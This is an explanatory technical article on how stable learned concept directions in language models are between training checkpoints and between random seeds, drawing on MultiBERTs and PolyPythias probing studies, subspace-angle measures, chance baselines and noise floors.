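# Stability of learned concept directions between training checkpoints and between random seeds

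## What is a concept direction, and what changes between checkpoints and between seeds?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that can be used to read or change a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. Researchers use these directions to find out what a model has learned, monitor it while it runs, and alter its output. Each direction is specific to one set of weights. If developers train the model further or retrain it from a different random seed, the weights change, and the direction can change too. Most of what is known about how much directions change comes from two collections of openly released models, the MultiBERTs and the PolyPythias.

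### From text to a direction

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector for each token and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output and adds it to the vector that came in:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + output of this layer

This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation, and the number of coordinates in an activation is the model's width. In a model of width 768, every activation is a point in 768-dimensional space.

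Suppose a model has activations with only two coordinates, and at some layer the word "wonderful" has the activation (4, 2), "pleasant" has (2, 0), "dull" has (1, 1) and "dreadful" has (−1, −1). The mean of the two positive words is (3, 1) and the mean of the two negative words is (0, 0). The simplest kind of concept direction is the difference of means, which here is (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1). We score a word's sentiment by projecting its activation onto this direction, which here means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The four words score 14, 6, 4 and −4. The two means score 10 and 0, and the midpoint between them, 5, separates the positive words from the negative ones.

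A concept direction can also come from a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score w·h + b from an activation h and turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, and w then serves as the concept direction. In the invented model, a probe trained to make the gap between the classes as wide as possible has the direction (1, −1), which gives both positive words a score of 2 and both negative words a score of 0. This direction is about 63° away from the difference of means, though both classify the four words correctly. The two directions differ because the words within each class are scattered along the diagonal (1, 1). The probe's direction is at right angles to that scatter, while the difference of means is calculated without regard to it. Two directions from the same model weights can thus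 differ widely just because they were fitted by different methods, so a comparison between models has to use the same method throughout.

Fitting methods can agree more closely in real models than in this example. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several methods found nearly the same sentiment direction in the residual stream. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and no labels, because it used a clustering algorithm to divide the activations into two groups. The more recent *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses averages. It derives a shared sentiment direction from mean differences in activations across 155 sentence frames and several tones and audiences, then checks the direction's alignment with held-out frames.

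When a property has more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per class, and the result is a subspace instead of a single line. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used probes of this kind for seven tasks, among them sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), part-of-speech tagging with 51 categories and topic classification with 20. Their probe does not look at one layer. It first forms a weighted sum of the activations from all layers, with weights that it learns together with the classifier:

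h(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_L h_L(x)

A probe trained only for accuracy can learn to map even random vectors to labels, so the training loss also penalizes probe weights that are far from a simple, sparse prior. This penalty and the mixing of layers both affect later comparisons. For example, if the property moves from one layer to another during training, the mixing weights α can change, and the probe's subspace then describes a different blend of layers than before.

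### Two comparisons on one grid

A run is one training of a model, from its initial weights to its last step. A step is a single update of the weights on a batch of text, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial weights and the order or grouping of the training data. Runs that are set up identically except for the seed are repetitions of the same experiment.

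The checkpoints of several such runs form a grid, with a row for each seed and a column for each training step. Fitting the same kind of probe to every checkpoint, on the same labelled examples, gives a direction v(seed, step) for each cell.

| | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | v(0, 1,000) | v(0, 10,000) | v(0, 143,000) |
| Seed 1 | v(1, 1,000) | v(1, 10,000) | v(1, 143,000) |
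| Seed 2 | v(2, 1,000) | v(2, 10,000) | v(2, 143,000) |

Within-run drift is the change in a concept direction between two checkpoints of one run. The between-seed difference is the difference between directions taken at the same step from runs with different seeds. Comparing directions from different runs at different steps mixes the two, so the result doesn't show which one is responsible.

Each checkpoint in a run inherits its weights from the one before, so the coordinates of the residual stream carry over at least in part. Runs with different seeds don't inherit weights from each other. Researchers also usually assume that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes carry no more meaning than the axes of a random rotation would. Two runs could therefore represent sentiment equally well but along unrelated directions.

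*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how much the probabilities that Pythia models assign to text differ between checkpoints and between seeds. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the KL divergence is typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training, after the warm-up, and about 0.01 to 0.05 late in training. Between fully trained 410-million-parameter models with different seeds, it is around 0.1. The divergence between late checkpoints is therefore roughly a tenth to a half of the divergence between seeds. That ratio depends on the checkpoint spacing, and 1,000 steps is less than one percent of a Pythia run. These measurements also cover only outputs, and two models can predict the same next word while having different internal concept directions.

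Whether a concept direction needs to be stable between checkpoints or between seeds depends on how it is used. If an engineer fits a probe at one checkpoint and keeps using it as training continues, the probe's validity depends only on how the direction drifts within that run, not on whether another seed would have produced a different direction. But if a researcher finds a direction in one released model and concludes that models trained this way represent sentiment along a line, the claim covers every seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, which is the particular model tested, from the procedure that produced it, which is the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. They note that most published results on the language model BERT rest on a small number of released checkpoints, and so are direct evidence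 only about artifacts.

Studies still tend to focus on one seed when more are available, because covering them all takes much more work. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, follows a 14-million-parameter Pythia model through all 154 of its checkpoints. Its primary analyses use the main release of each model, and an appendix covers the other seeds. Analyzing every seed at every checkpoint would multiply the work by ten.

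Neither kind of stability implies the other. A run might settle on a sentiment direction early and keep it, while every other run settles on a different one. A probe trained on that run would then keep working at later checkpoints but fail on other seeds. Alternatively, every run might pass through the same sequence of directions at the same steps. A probe would then stop working later in the same run, but a finding at any given step would hold for every seed. Distinguishing these cases requires several seeds and several checkpoints per seed.

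### The MultiBERTs

BERT is an encoder that processes a whole passage at once and learns by predicting masked tokens. Sellam and colleagues at Google Research trained 25 copies of its "Base" version, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books called BooksCorpus. Each run lasted two million steps, with 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step and up to 80 masked tokens per sequence. Changing the seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why such repetitions are rare.

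Sellam and colleagues released a final checkpoint for all 25 runs, which allows 300 pairwise comparisons between seeds at step two million. They released intermediate checkpoints for only five of the runs, 28 for each, so each earlier step allows only ten comparisons. These ten are not independent, because they reuse the same five models.

The MultiBERTs intermediate checkpoints come every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 steps after that. The first trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, is one percent of the way through the run, so the release can't be used to trace how a direction changes before then. By that step, a run has processed about 2.6 billion token positions (20,000 × 256 × 512), although it has had to predict at most 0.4 billion masked tokens. Relative to the length of the run, the earliest stage of training that can be studied is therefore later in the MultiBERTs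 than in the PolyPythias.

### The PolyPythias

Pythia is a suite of decoder models, which process text from left to right and learn to predict the next token, as most current chat models do. The original suite has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), with one training run per size for most purposes. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), bringing the total to ten seeds per size and fifty runs across those sizes.

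Every run has 154 checkpoints. The first is at step 0, before any training, and the next ten are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. After that, there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end of the run at step 143,000. The training text is the non-deduplicated version of the Pile, a curated collection of mostly English documents containing about 300 billion tokens. Each step uses 1,024 sequences, or slightly more than two million tokens. Each of the five model sizes therefore has a complete grid of directions, with ten rows for the seeds, 154 columns for the checkpoints, and 45 pairs of seeds in each column. Probes fitted at step 0 provide a baseline for how much one can extract from an untrained network.

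Two PolyPythias runs train on different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order. The training code shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end, and then cuts the resulting stream into sequences of 2,049 tokens (2,048 inputs and one more so that the last input has a target). Take three invented documents, A with 1,500 tokens, B with 900 and C with 2,000. If the shuffle puts them in the order A, B, C, the first sequence holds all of A and the first 549 tokens of B. In the order C, A, B, it holds all of C and the first 49 tokens of A. Because the cuts fall in different places and different texts end up next to each other, hardly any sequence in one run appears exactly in another. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore write "batch composition" rather than "data order". Differences between PolyPythias seeds reflect both different initial weights and different training sequences,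 and separating the two effects takes extra runs that vary one and hold the other fixed.

Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) and ended with accuracy well outside the range of the others. An average over all ten mixes ordinary variation between seeds with two partly failed runs. Later users have chosen their own subsets. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) kept eight ensemble members at 410 million parameters and six at 14 million. Two studies that both report results "across PolyPythias seeds" may therefore describe different sets of models.

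Pythia's training schedule gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, over the whole run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the saved checkpoints have no separate cooldown. The checkpoint at step 50,000 was therefore saved while the learning rate was still well above its final value, whereas a model meant to train for only 50,000 steps would have ended with smaller updates. When a direction drifts less late in a run, the shrinking updates could explain this, as could the model having settled on a way of representing the concept.

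### Other families and the size limit

Several other groups have used the same training recipe with several seeds. In 2021, the Mistral project at Stanford released ten GPT-2 models, five seeds at each of two sizes, with about 600 checkpoints per run. Van der Wal and colleagues give the sizes as 124 and 355 million parameters. They also describe ten runs of Llama-2-7B (seven billion parameters), trained on 210 billion tokens, with 21 checkpoints studied. Those runs would be useful for studying seed effects in larger models, but their developers have not published the checkpoints.

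*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) introduced the Parc models, which include six seeds each of the Pythia transformer and two architectures without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. Each run has 73 closely spaced checkpoints but stops after 4,000 steps. At 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, that is 2.1 billion tokens, which a PolyPythias run reaches at step 1,000. The Parc models can help show how directions first form, but they don't allow a comparison with late training.

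*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap at most sizes. It includes models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes up to one billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. All three runs are complete only at the largest size. At the smaller sizes, according to the paper, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned compute. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) released twenty one-billion-parameter models, ten that vary the initialisation and ten that vary the data order.

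Delphi, published by the Marin project in 2026, is the largest openly released model family with repeated seeds that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use for their main comparisons. They list three seeds at each of eleven sizes between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters. The model card for one Delphi model, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, mentions released training intermediates and a largest run of 25 billion parameters. Across the sizes with three seeds, the training budget grows with model size, from 1.2 to 160 billion tokens, so a trend from small models to large ones would combine the effects of size and longer training. Three seeds also give only three pairs to compare at each size, too few to tell an unusual run from ordinary variation.

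A small number of models suitable for a test at several billion parameters now exist, but the measurements mostly have not been made. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used Delphi to study how much the predictions of different seeds disagree, and found that the disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. They did not examine activations, and models whose predictions disagree less could have either similar or quite different internal directions. Direct evidence on concept directions across seeds still comes mainly from BERT-Base, with roughly 110 million parameters, and from Pythia models of at most 410 million. In the PolyPythias, the probe measurements follow very similar trajectories from the smallest size to the largest, which is some reason to expect the pattern to continue in larger models. But 410 million parameters is less than a twentieth of the largest Delphi size with three seeds, and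 a trend among smaller models cannot establish what happens at larger sizes.

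## How is the angle between two directions measured, and what would chance give?

The standard measure of how far apart two concept directions lie is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the invented two-coordinate model, the sentiment directions were (3, 1) and (1, −1). The products of their matching coordinates sum to 2 and their lengths are √10 and √2, so the cosine is about 0.45 and the angle is about 63°. Because the formula divides by the lengths, doubling a probe's weights does not change the cosine.

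### Random directions in many dimensions

Whether 63° is a large angle depends on the width of the model. Two random lines in a plane are equally likely to meet at any angle from 0° to 90°, so 63° would be unremarkable. In 768 dimensions, the width of BERT-Base, an angle of 63° would be strong evidence that the two directions are related.

To see why, we can rotate the coordinates so that one direction lies along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 768 coordinates add up to 1, and for a random direction all coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/768. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, and about two thirds of random pairs lie between 88° and 92°.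 An angle of 80° has a cosine of 0.17, nearly five standard deviations from the mean, so it indicates a weak similarity that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Uniformly random directions are a lenient baseline. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, so directions fitted to unrelated labels can be closer together than random ones. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels would give a stricter baseline.

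### Principal subspace angles

A probe with several classes gives a subspace, and comparing two subspaces takes more than one cosine. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) used principal subspace angles to compare probes fitted to the MultiBERTs, and van der Wal and colleagues later applied the same method to the PolyPythias.

The calculation first replaces each probe's weight vectors with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace. The basis vectors for probes A and B form the columns of the matrices Q_A and Q_B, respectively. The product Q_AᵀQ_B contains the cosine of the angle between each basis vector of A and each basis vector of B.

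The largest singular value of this product is the highest cosine between any direction in A and any direction in B. The second is the highest cosine between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. The arccosines of the singular values are the principal angles, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace.

As an invented example in three dimensions, suppose probe A has the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and probe B has (0, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 4). An orthonormal basis for A is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and one for B is (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The matrix of cosines is

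| | (0, 1, 0) from B | (0.6, 0, 0.8) from B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) from A | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) from A | 1 | 0 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0° and 53°. The subspaces share one direction, even though the two probes' weight vectors for the first class, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), are at right angles. Principal angles compare only the spans, so they ignore sign and which class each vector belongs to. A probe whose direction has reversed would get every answer wrong, but its subspace angle to the original would be 0°.

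The invented probes are about as far apart as chance would put them, even though the mean of the two angles is only 27°. Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so one of the angles is 0° whatever the probes have learned. The other is about 54°, and for random planes it averages 57°.

### Chance levels for subspaces

The same effect occurs on a smaller scale in real models. On average, a random 51-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures 51/768, or 6.6%, of the squared length of any fixed vector. The squared cosines between two such subspaces therefore average 6.6%, which corresponds to an angle of 75°. The angles themselves have a mean of about 77° and a median of about 78°. Part-of-speech tagging has 51 classes, so unrelated subspaces would typically give an angle in the high seventies.

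The individual angles spread much more widely. Collins gives the exact distribution of the squared cosines for random subspaces of any finite dimension in *Product of random projections, Jacobi ensembles and universality problems*. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives the distribution that the angles approach as the dimensions grow. The table uses this theory to approximate what random subspaces would give for some of the probes used on the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias. None of its figures were measured on a model.

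| Subspace | Model width | Smallest angle | Mean angle | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 768 | 88° | 88° | 88° |
| Topic, 20 classes | 768 | 73° | 82° | 90° |
| Part of speech, 51 classes | 768 | 61° | 77° | 90° |
| Semantic tags, 69 classes | 768 | 56° | 75° | 90° |
| Part of speech, 51 classes | 128 | 13° | 53° | 90° |

The last row uses the width of the smallest Pythia model, where chance gives a mean angle of 53°. The same angle would be far from chance in BERT-Base. Semantic tagging is a more extreme case at the Pythia width, because two 69-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space must share at least ten dimensions, so at least ten of their angles must be 0°. Comparing raw angles across Pythia sizes, or across tasks within one size, therefore mixes differences between probes with differences in the chance level.

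### Which angle does a study report?

A single published angle for a 51-class probe summarizes up to 51 angles, and the table shows how much the choice of summary matters. The formula in *Subspace Chronicles* produces the full list of angles, but the paper's text does not give the rule for reducing that list to the single values in its plots. The PolyPythias paper does not give the rule either.

Related work by the same first author suggests that the measure is the mean angle. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) used "mean subspace angles" to compare probes for different languages. Müller-Eberstein's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Linguistic Variation* (2024), includes both studies and defines the measure once for both. But software conventions differ. The subspace angle function in the Python library SciPy returns every angle, largest first,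 while MATLAB and Octave return only the largest, according to SciPy's documentation.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes from different MultiBERTs seeds are consistently more than 80° apart, but the meaning of this figure depends on whether it is the mean angle or the largest. If it is the mean, it exceeds the chance level for part-of-speech and semantic tagging, so the probes would be further apart than random subspaces of full dimension. This could happen if the sparse prior left the probes with fewer effective dimensions than classes. If it is the largest angle, chance would give almost exactly 90°, and even subspaces that overlap a great deal could exceed 80°. For tasks with two or three classes, the choice between mean and largest hardly matters, because all the chance angles are close to 90°.

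### The noise floor

Two estimates of a concept direction will lie some angle apart even when they are fitted to the same frozen checkpoint, if they use different samples of text. This angle is the noise floor. An angle between checkpoints or seeds is evidence of a change in the model only to the extent that it exceeds this floor.

Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behavior more or less likely. They are a useful case because they are simple to estimate. One common method takes pairs of prompts, one showing the behavior and one not, and averages the differences between their activations.

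The number of pairs needed depends on how well the individual differences agree. As a derivation, suppose all the differences have the same length and the cosine between any two of them averages r. Two steering vectors computed from separate sets of n pairs then have an expected cosine of about

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.1, two vectors from 10 pairs each are about 58° apart. The angle falls to 23° with 100 pairs each and to 8° with 1,000. With r = 0.01, two vectors from 100 pairs each are still 60° apart, so a sample size that is ample for one concept can be much too small for another.

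Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this agreement as the cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector computed from them, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about the behavior and personality of AI assistants. Steering worked more reliably where the agreement was higher. Together with the derivation, this suggests that the behaviors that are hardest to steer also tend to have the noisiest directions, and so need the most examples before their directions are compared across checkpoints.

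Braun also compared seven types of training prompt and found that they produced distinct directions for the same behavior, although the vectors steered about equally well. Averaging over more pairs makes each direction more precise, but it won't remove the differences between prompt types. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same prompts and fitting method.

Cosines can make noise look smaller than it is. A cosine of 0.9 between two estimates corresponds to an angle of 26°, which is more than the roughly 20° between consecutive Pythia checkpoints at the end of training. The Pythia figures come from probe subspaces, not steering vectors.

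Noise also makes it harder to measure how far a direction has moved. If the errors in two estimates are independent and at right angles to the true directions, the measured cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by the cosine between repeated estimates of the same direction. Suppose repeated estimates have a cosine of 0.9 and the true direction moves by 20° between two checkpoints. The measured angle is then about 32°, compared with 26° if the direction had not moved. The 32° overstates the movement, but subtracting the 26° due to noise leaves only about 6°, which understates it.

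Probes are also noisy because their training usually depends on random initial weights, the order of the examples and when training stops. Rare classes are a particular problem for subspace angles. Some part-of-speech tags have very few examples, so the data barely determine their weight vectors. An orthonormal basis discards the lengths of the vectors, so a poorly determined dimension counts as much as one supported by thousands of nouns.

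The published studies don't include the repeated fits needed to measure this floor. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues analyzed 290 checkpoints on nine tasks and report 2,610 probing runs, one for each checkpoint and task. They use probes fitted at step 0 as a control for how much information a probe finds, but this control doesn't measure the angle between two probes fitted to the same checkpoint. Fitting each probe twice at a few checkpoints, with different probe seeds and different halves of the labelled data, would be enough to measure it.

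### The seed of the instrument and the seed of the model

The random seed used to fit a direction is separate from the seed used to train the model, and changing either can change the results. The fitting seed can have a large effect on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use them to find concepts without labels.

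Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same frozen model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed for the initial weights. Each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once using the detecting vectors and once using the writing vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same match and both cosines were at least 0.7.

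Only 30% of the features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a dictionary of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M. The cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 46°, so features did not need near-identical directions to match. The threshold is still far above chance. If the features were random 768-dimensional directions, the best match for any one of them among 33,000 candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.15, by a calculation like the one for single directions.

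Adding more autoencoders produced matches for some of the remaining features, but with nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, such as abbreviations in legal citations.

The overlap depends heavily on the design of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features, and rose with longer training. A few broad directions are much more repeatable than a hundred thousand narrow ones. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, repeated the test with a dictionary of only 15 features, trained on sentence-level activations from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched, with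 a mean cosine of 0.886.

Each test used one frozen model, so these figures show how much disagreement to expect when the model stays the same, not how much language models differ between seeds. If researchers trained the same kind of 33,000-feature autoencoder on each of two PolyPythias models and found that 42% of the features were shared, that share would be no lower than for two autoencoders trained on a single model.

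A shared instrument seed can cause the opposite error. Another research group had used a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and reported that features matched well across neighboring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, and they argue that the good match probably depends on this. Starting from the same dictionary can be part of the reason autoencoders end up with similar ones. Varying the instrument seed on a fixed model, as well as varying the model seed, would reveal both problems.

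Concept directions fitted to labels are less affected by the random seed used in fitting. A difference of means uses no seed, so the same examples always give the same direction. An ordinary linear probe with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so fits that run to completion should agree. The MultiBERTs and PolyPythias probes mix layers and use a sparse prior, which removes that guarantee, so different probe seeds could give different solutions.

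### How checkpoint spacing changes the angle

Within-run drift also depends on how many steps separate the two checkpoints. The published measurements for both model families are between consecutive checkpoints, which are unevenly spaced.

For the MultiBERTs, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues added their own early checkpoints to the official ones. Their checkpoints are 100 steps apart up to step 1,000 (apart from an extra one at step 10), then 1,000 steps apart up to step 20,000. After that, the official checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart at first and 100,000 steps apart later. One of the last angles therefore covers a hundred times as many steps as an angle at step 5,000. When consecutive angles shrink despite these widening gaps, the change per step slows even more than it appears to in the plot.

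Part of the early rise in angle in the PolyPythias may come from the widening gaps between checkpoints. The gaps double until step 512, and the first full gap of 1,000 steps ends at step 2,000. If van der Wal and colleagues probed every checkpoint, the gaps stop growing around the step where they report that the angle peaks. They link the peak to the learning rate, which also reaches its maximum there.

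The paper does not state which checkpoints the probes used. Its benchmark scores come from a smaller set of checkpoints, spaced 10,000 steps apart from step 3,000 onward. If the probes used the same set, each angle from late in training covers 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, and the implied drift per step is much smaller.

Even with equal gaps between checkpoints, the angles between consecutive checkpoints don't determine the total change. Suppose a direction moves by 5° from one checkpoint to the next, ten times. If it always turns the same way, it ends up 50° from where it started. If each move is in a new random direction at right angles to the current one, the cosines multiply, and the total is about 16°. If it jumps back and forth between two positions, it is never more than 5° from the start.

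The same angles between consecutive checkpoints allow a wider range of total change over a longer interval. For example, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart might differ by 20°, about the size of the late Pythia angles, from step 100,000 to step 143,000. If the direction made 43 independent random moves of 20°, it would end about 86° from where it started, which is nearly perpendicular. If the direction were fixed and the 20° came entirely from estimation noise, the first and last estimates would still differ by 20°.

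Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the last one, would distinguish drift from noise, as would measuring angles across several gaps, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps. The angle grows with the gap if the direction is still drifting, and stays the same if only noise produces it. Repeated fits at a single checkpoint give the angle at a gap of zero.

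## Do directions move less within a run than they differ between seeds?

Directions move less between neighboring checkpoints than they differ between seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues first made this comparison in 2023, using the MultiBERTs. Late in training, the subspaces of their probes turned by 5° to 20° from one checkpoint to the next, while probes for the same task from different seeds were more than 80° apart at every step. The contrast is less clear over a whole run, because small turns can add up and a direction found early in training can be far from the final one.

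### Probes on the MultiBERTs

The 290 models in the study are 58 checkpoints from each of five seeds. The nine tasks are part-of-speech tagging, syntactic dependencies, semantic tagging, named entities, coreference (finding words that refer to the same thing), topic, sentiment, question answering, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each probe classifies single tokens, so in the sentiment task every token in a film review snippet has the label of the whole snippet.

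The loss that each probe minimizes is a description length, measured in bits:

description length = bits to state the labels, given the probe's predictions + bits to state the probe

The first term is small when the probe predicts the labels confidently and correctly. The second term penalizes moving away from the sparse prior.

The prior gives each activation coordinate a learned scale that multiplies its weights for every class. When that scale shrinks to almost zero, the coordinate has almost no effect on the probe. The fitted subspace therefore depends on the model's axes. If all of a model's activations were rotated, the same procedure would give more weight to different coordinates, and the new subspace would not be an exact rotated copy of the old one. This matters more between seeds than within a run, because the axes carry over at least partly from one checkpoint to the next.

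The probes' scores show when the models learned each task. These are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each class and then average over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final scores by around step 10,000. Dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000, and named entities were still improving after that. For part of speech, the description length kept shrinking after the score leveled off.

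The subspaces also kept rotating. The angle between subspaces at consecutive checkpoints was large after the first 100 steps, fell until about step 1,000, stayed at about 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and then fell to between 5° and 20° by the end of training. An angle of 45° corresponds to a cosine of 0.71, and angles of 20° or less to cosines of at least 0.94.

Shrinking weight updates may explain part of the late decline, but not the whole pattern. The MultiBERTs' learning rate rises for the first 10,000 steps and then falls gradually, but some of the largest angles come from the first 100 steps, when the rate had barely begun to rise. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also note that the angles do not strictly follow the learning rate schedule.

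Probes from different seeds were never as close as probes from neighboring checkpoints. At the same step, they stayed more than 80° apart throughout training, while probes from runs that shared their initial weights but used slightly different text were roughly 60° apart. For most of these tasks, 80° is at or near the chance level, whereas 45° is far from it.

This ordering holds whether the published values are mean or largest angles, because both comparisons use the same formula. If they are largest angles, every direction in a subspace late in a run lies within 20° of the previous checkpoint's subspace.

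The seeds did agree on depth. From each probe's layer weights, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues computed a center of gravity, which is the average layer that the probe reads:

center of gravity = 0·α₀ + 1·α₁ + … + 12·α₁₂

For all tasks, the center of gravity fell into the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000, then rose until about step 10,000. By step 500,000 the tasks had separated, with topic in the lower layers, the grammatical tasks in the middle, and sentiment and inference higher up. The center of gravity varied little between seeds, so differences in depth are unlikely to explain angles above 80°. They still could, because a probe that reads only layer 6 has the same center of gravity as one that reads layers 0 and 12 equally.

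Depth is a bigger complication within a run. The climb through the layers happens partly during the period of 45° turns, so some of that turning may come from the changing mixture of layers.

### The same probes on the PolyPythias

In 2025, Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the within-run measurements on decoder models. They used seven of the nine tasks, leaving out question answering and natural language inference, and averaged the results over the seeds for each of the five model sizes.

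Scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000 and then stayed level for most tasks, except in the smaller models. Description lengths, as a fraction of the length for an untrained model, changed over the same steps. On semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, that fraction ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models above 100 million parameters than in smaller ones. Size made little difference on grammatical tasks.

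The angle between consecutive checkpoints rose until step 1,000, plateaued until step 10,000 and fell to about 20° by the end. From step 1,000 onward, this pattern resembles that of the MultiBERTs, despite the different architecture and training objective. But a small angle does not guarantee that a model keeps what it learned. In the 14-million-parameter models, scores got worse late in training even though the subspaces were turning slowly.

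Van der Wal and colleagues measured how similar the curves are across model sizes. For each size, they joined the angles for all tasks and checkpoints into one series, then correlated the series for each pair of sizes. The average correlation was 0.94 for the angles, 0.99 for macro-F1 and 0.98 for description length.

This correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. For example, hypothetical angles of 60°, 40° and 20° in one model and 50°, 40° and 30° in another would have a correlation of exactly 1. Models of all sizes also share a warm-up period and a sequence of saved checkpoints, which would push their curves toward a common shape. The correlation cannot compare the directions themselves, because models of different widths don't share an activation space.

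### What "similar across seeds" means

Van der Wal and colleagues introduce their probing results by saying that token representations "remain similar across seeds". Their three measures are macro-F1, description length and the angle between consecutive checkpoints of the same run. When these vary little between seeds, the seeds are learning the tasks equally well and at the same time, and their subspaces are turning at similar speeds. None of these measures compares one seed's subspace with another's, so the results don't show that different seeds have similar concept directions, which would contradict the MultiBERTs result.

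How far a direction moves within each run doesn't determine whether two runs learn similar directions. Suppose the sentiment direction in run A turns by 45° and then by 20°, always within the plane of the first two coordinates, while the direction in run B makes the same turns within the plane of the third and fourth coordinates. If both probes classify every sentence correctly, the runs have identical scores and identical angles between consecutive checkpoints, but their directions are at right angles to each other at every checkpoint.

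The MultiBERTs come close to this case, since seeds whose subspaces are more than 80° apart differ only slightly in performance. The published results don't show whether the same is true of the PolyPythias, and the appendices to the PolyPythias paper give no angles between seeds.

### How far does a direction move over a whole run?

The 5° to 20° figure covers one gap between checkpoints, whereas the figure of more than 80° covers the full distance between two runs. A fairer comparison would use the angle between an early checkpoint and the final one, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues do not state. The table shows what their consecutive angles would allow for that angle, if each subspace is treated as a single direction and every gap in a stretch of training is assumed to have the same angle.

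| Stretch of training | Gaps | Angle per gap | Total if moves go back and forth | Total if moves are random and independent | Total if all moves go the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 10,000 | 9 | 45° | 45° or less | 87° | reaches 90° |
| Steps 200,000 to 2 million | 18 | 5° | 5° or less | 21° | reaches 90° |
| Steps 200,000 to 2 million | 18 | 20° | 20° or less | 71° | reaches 90° |

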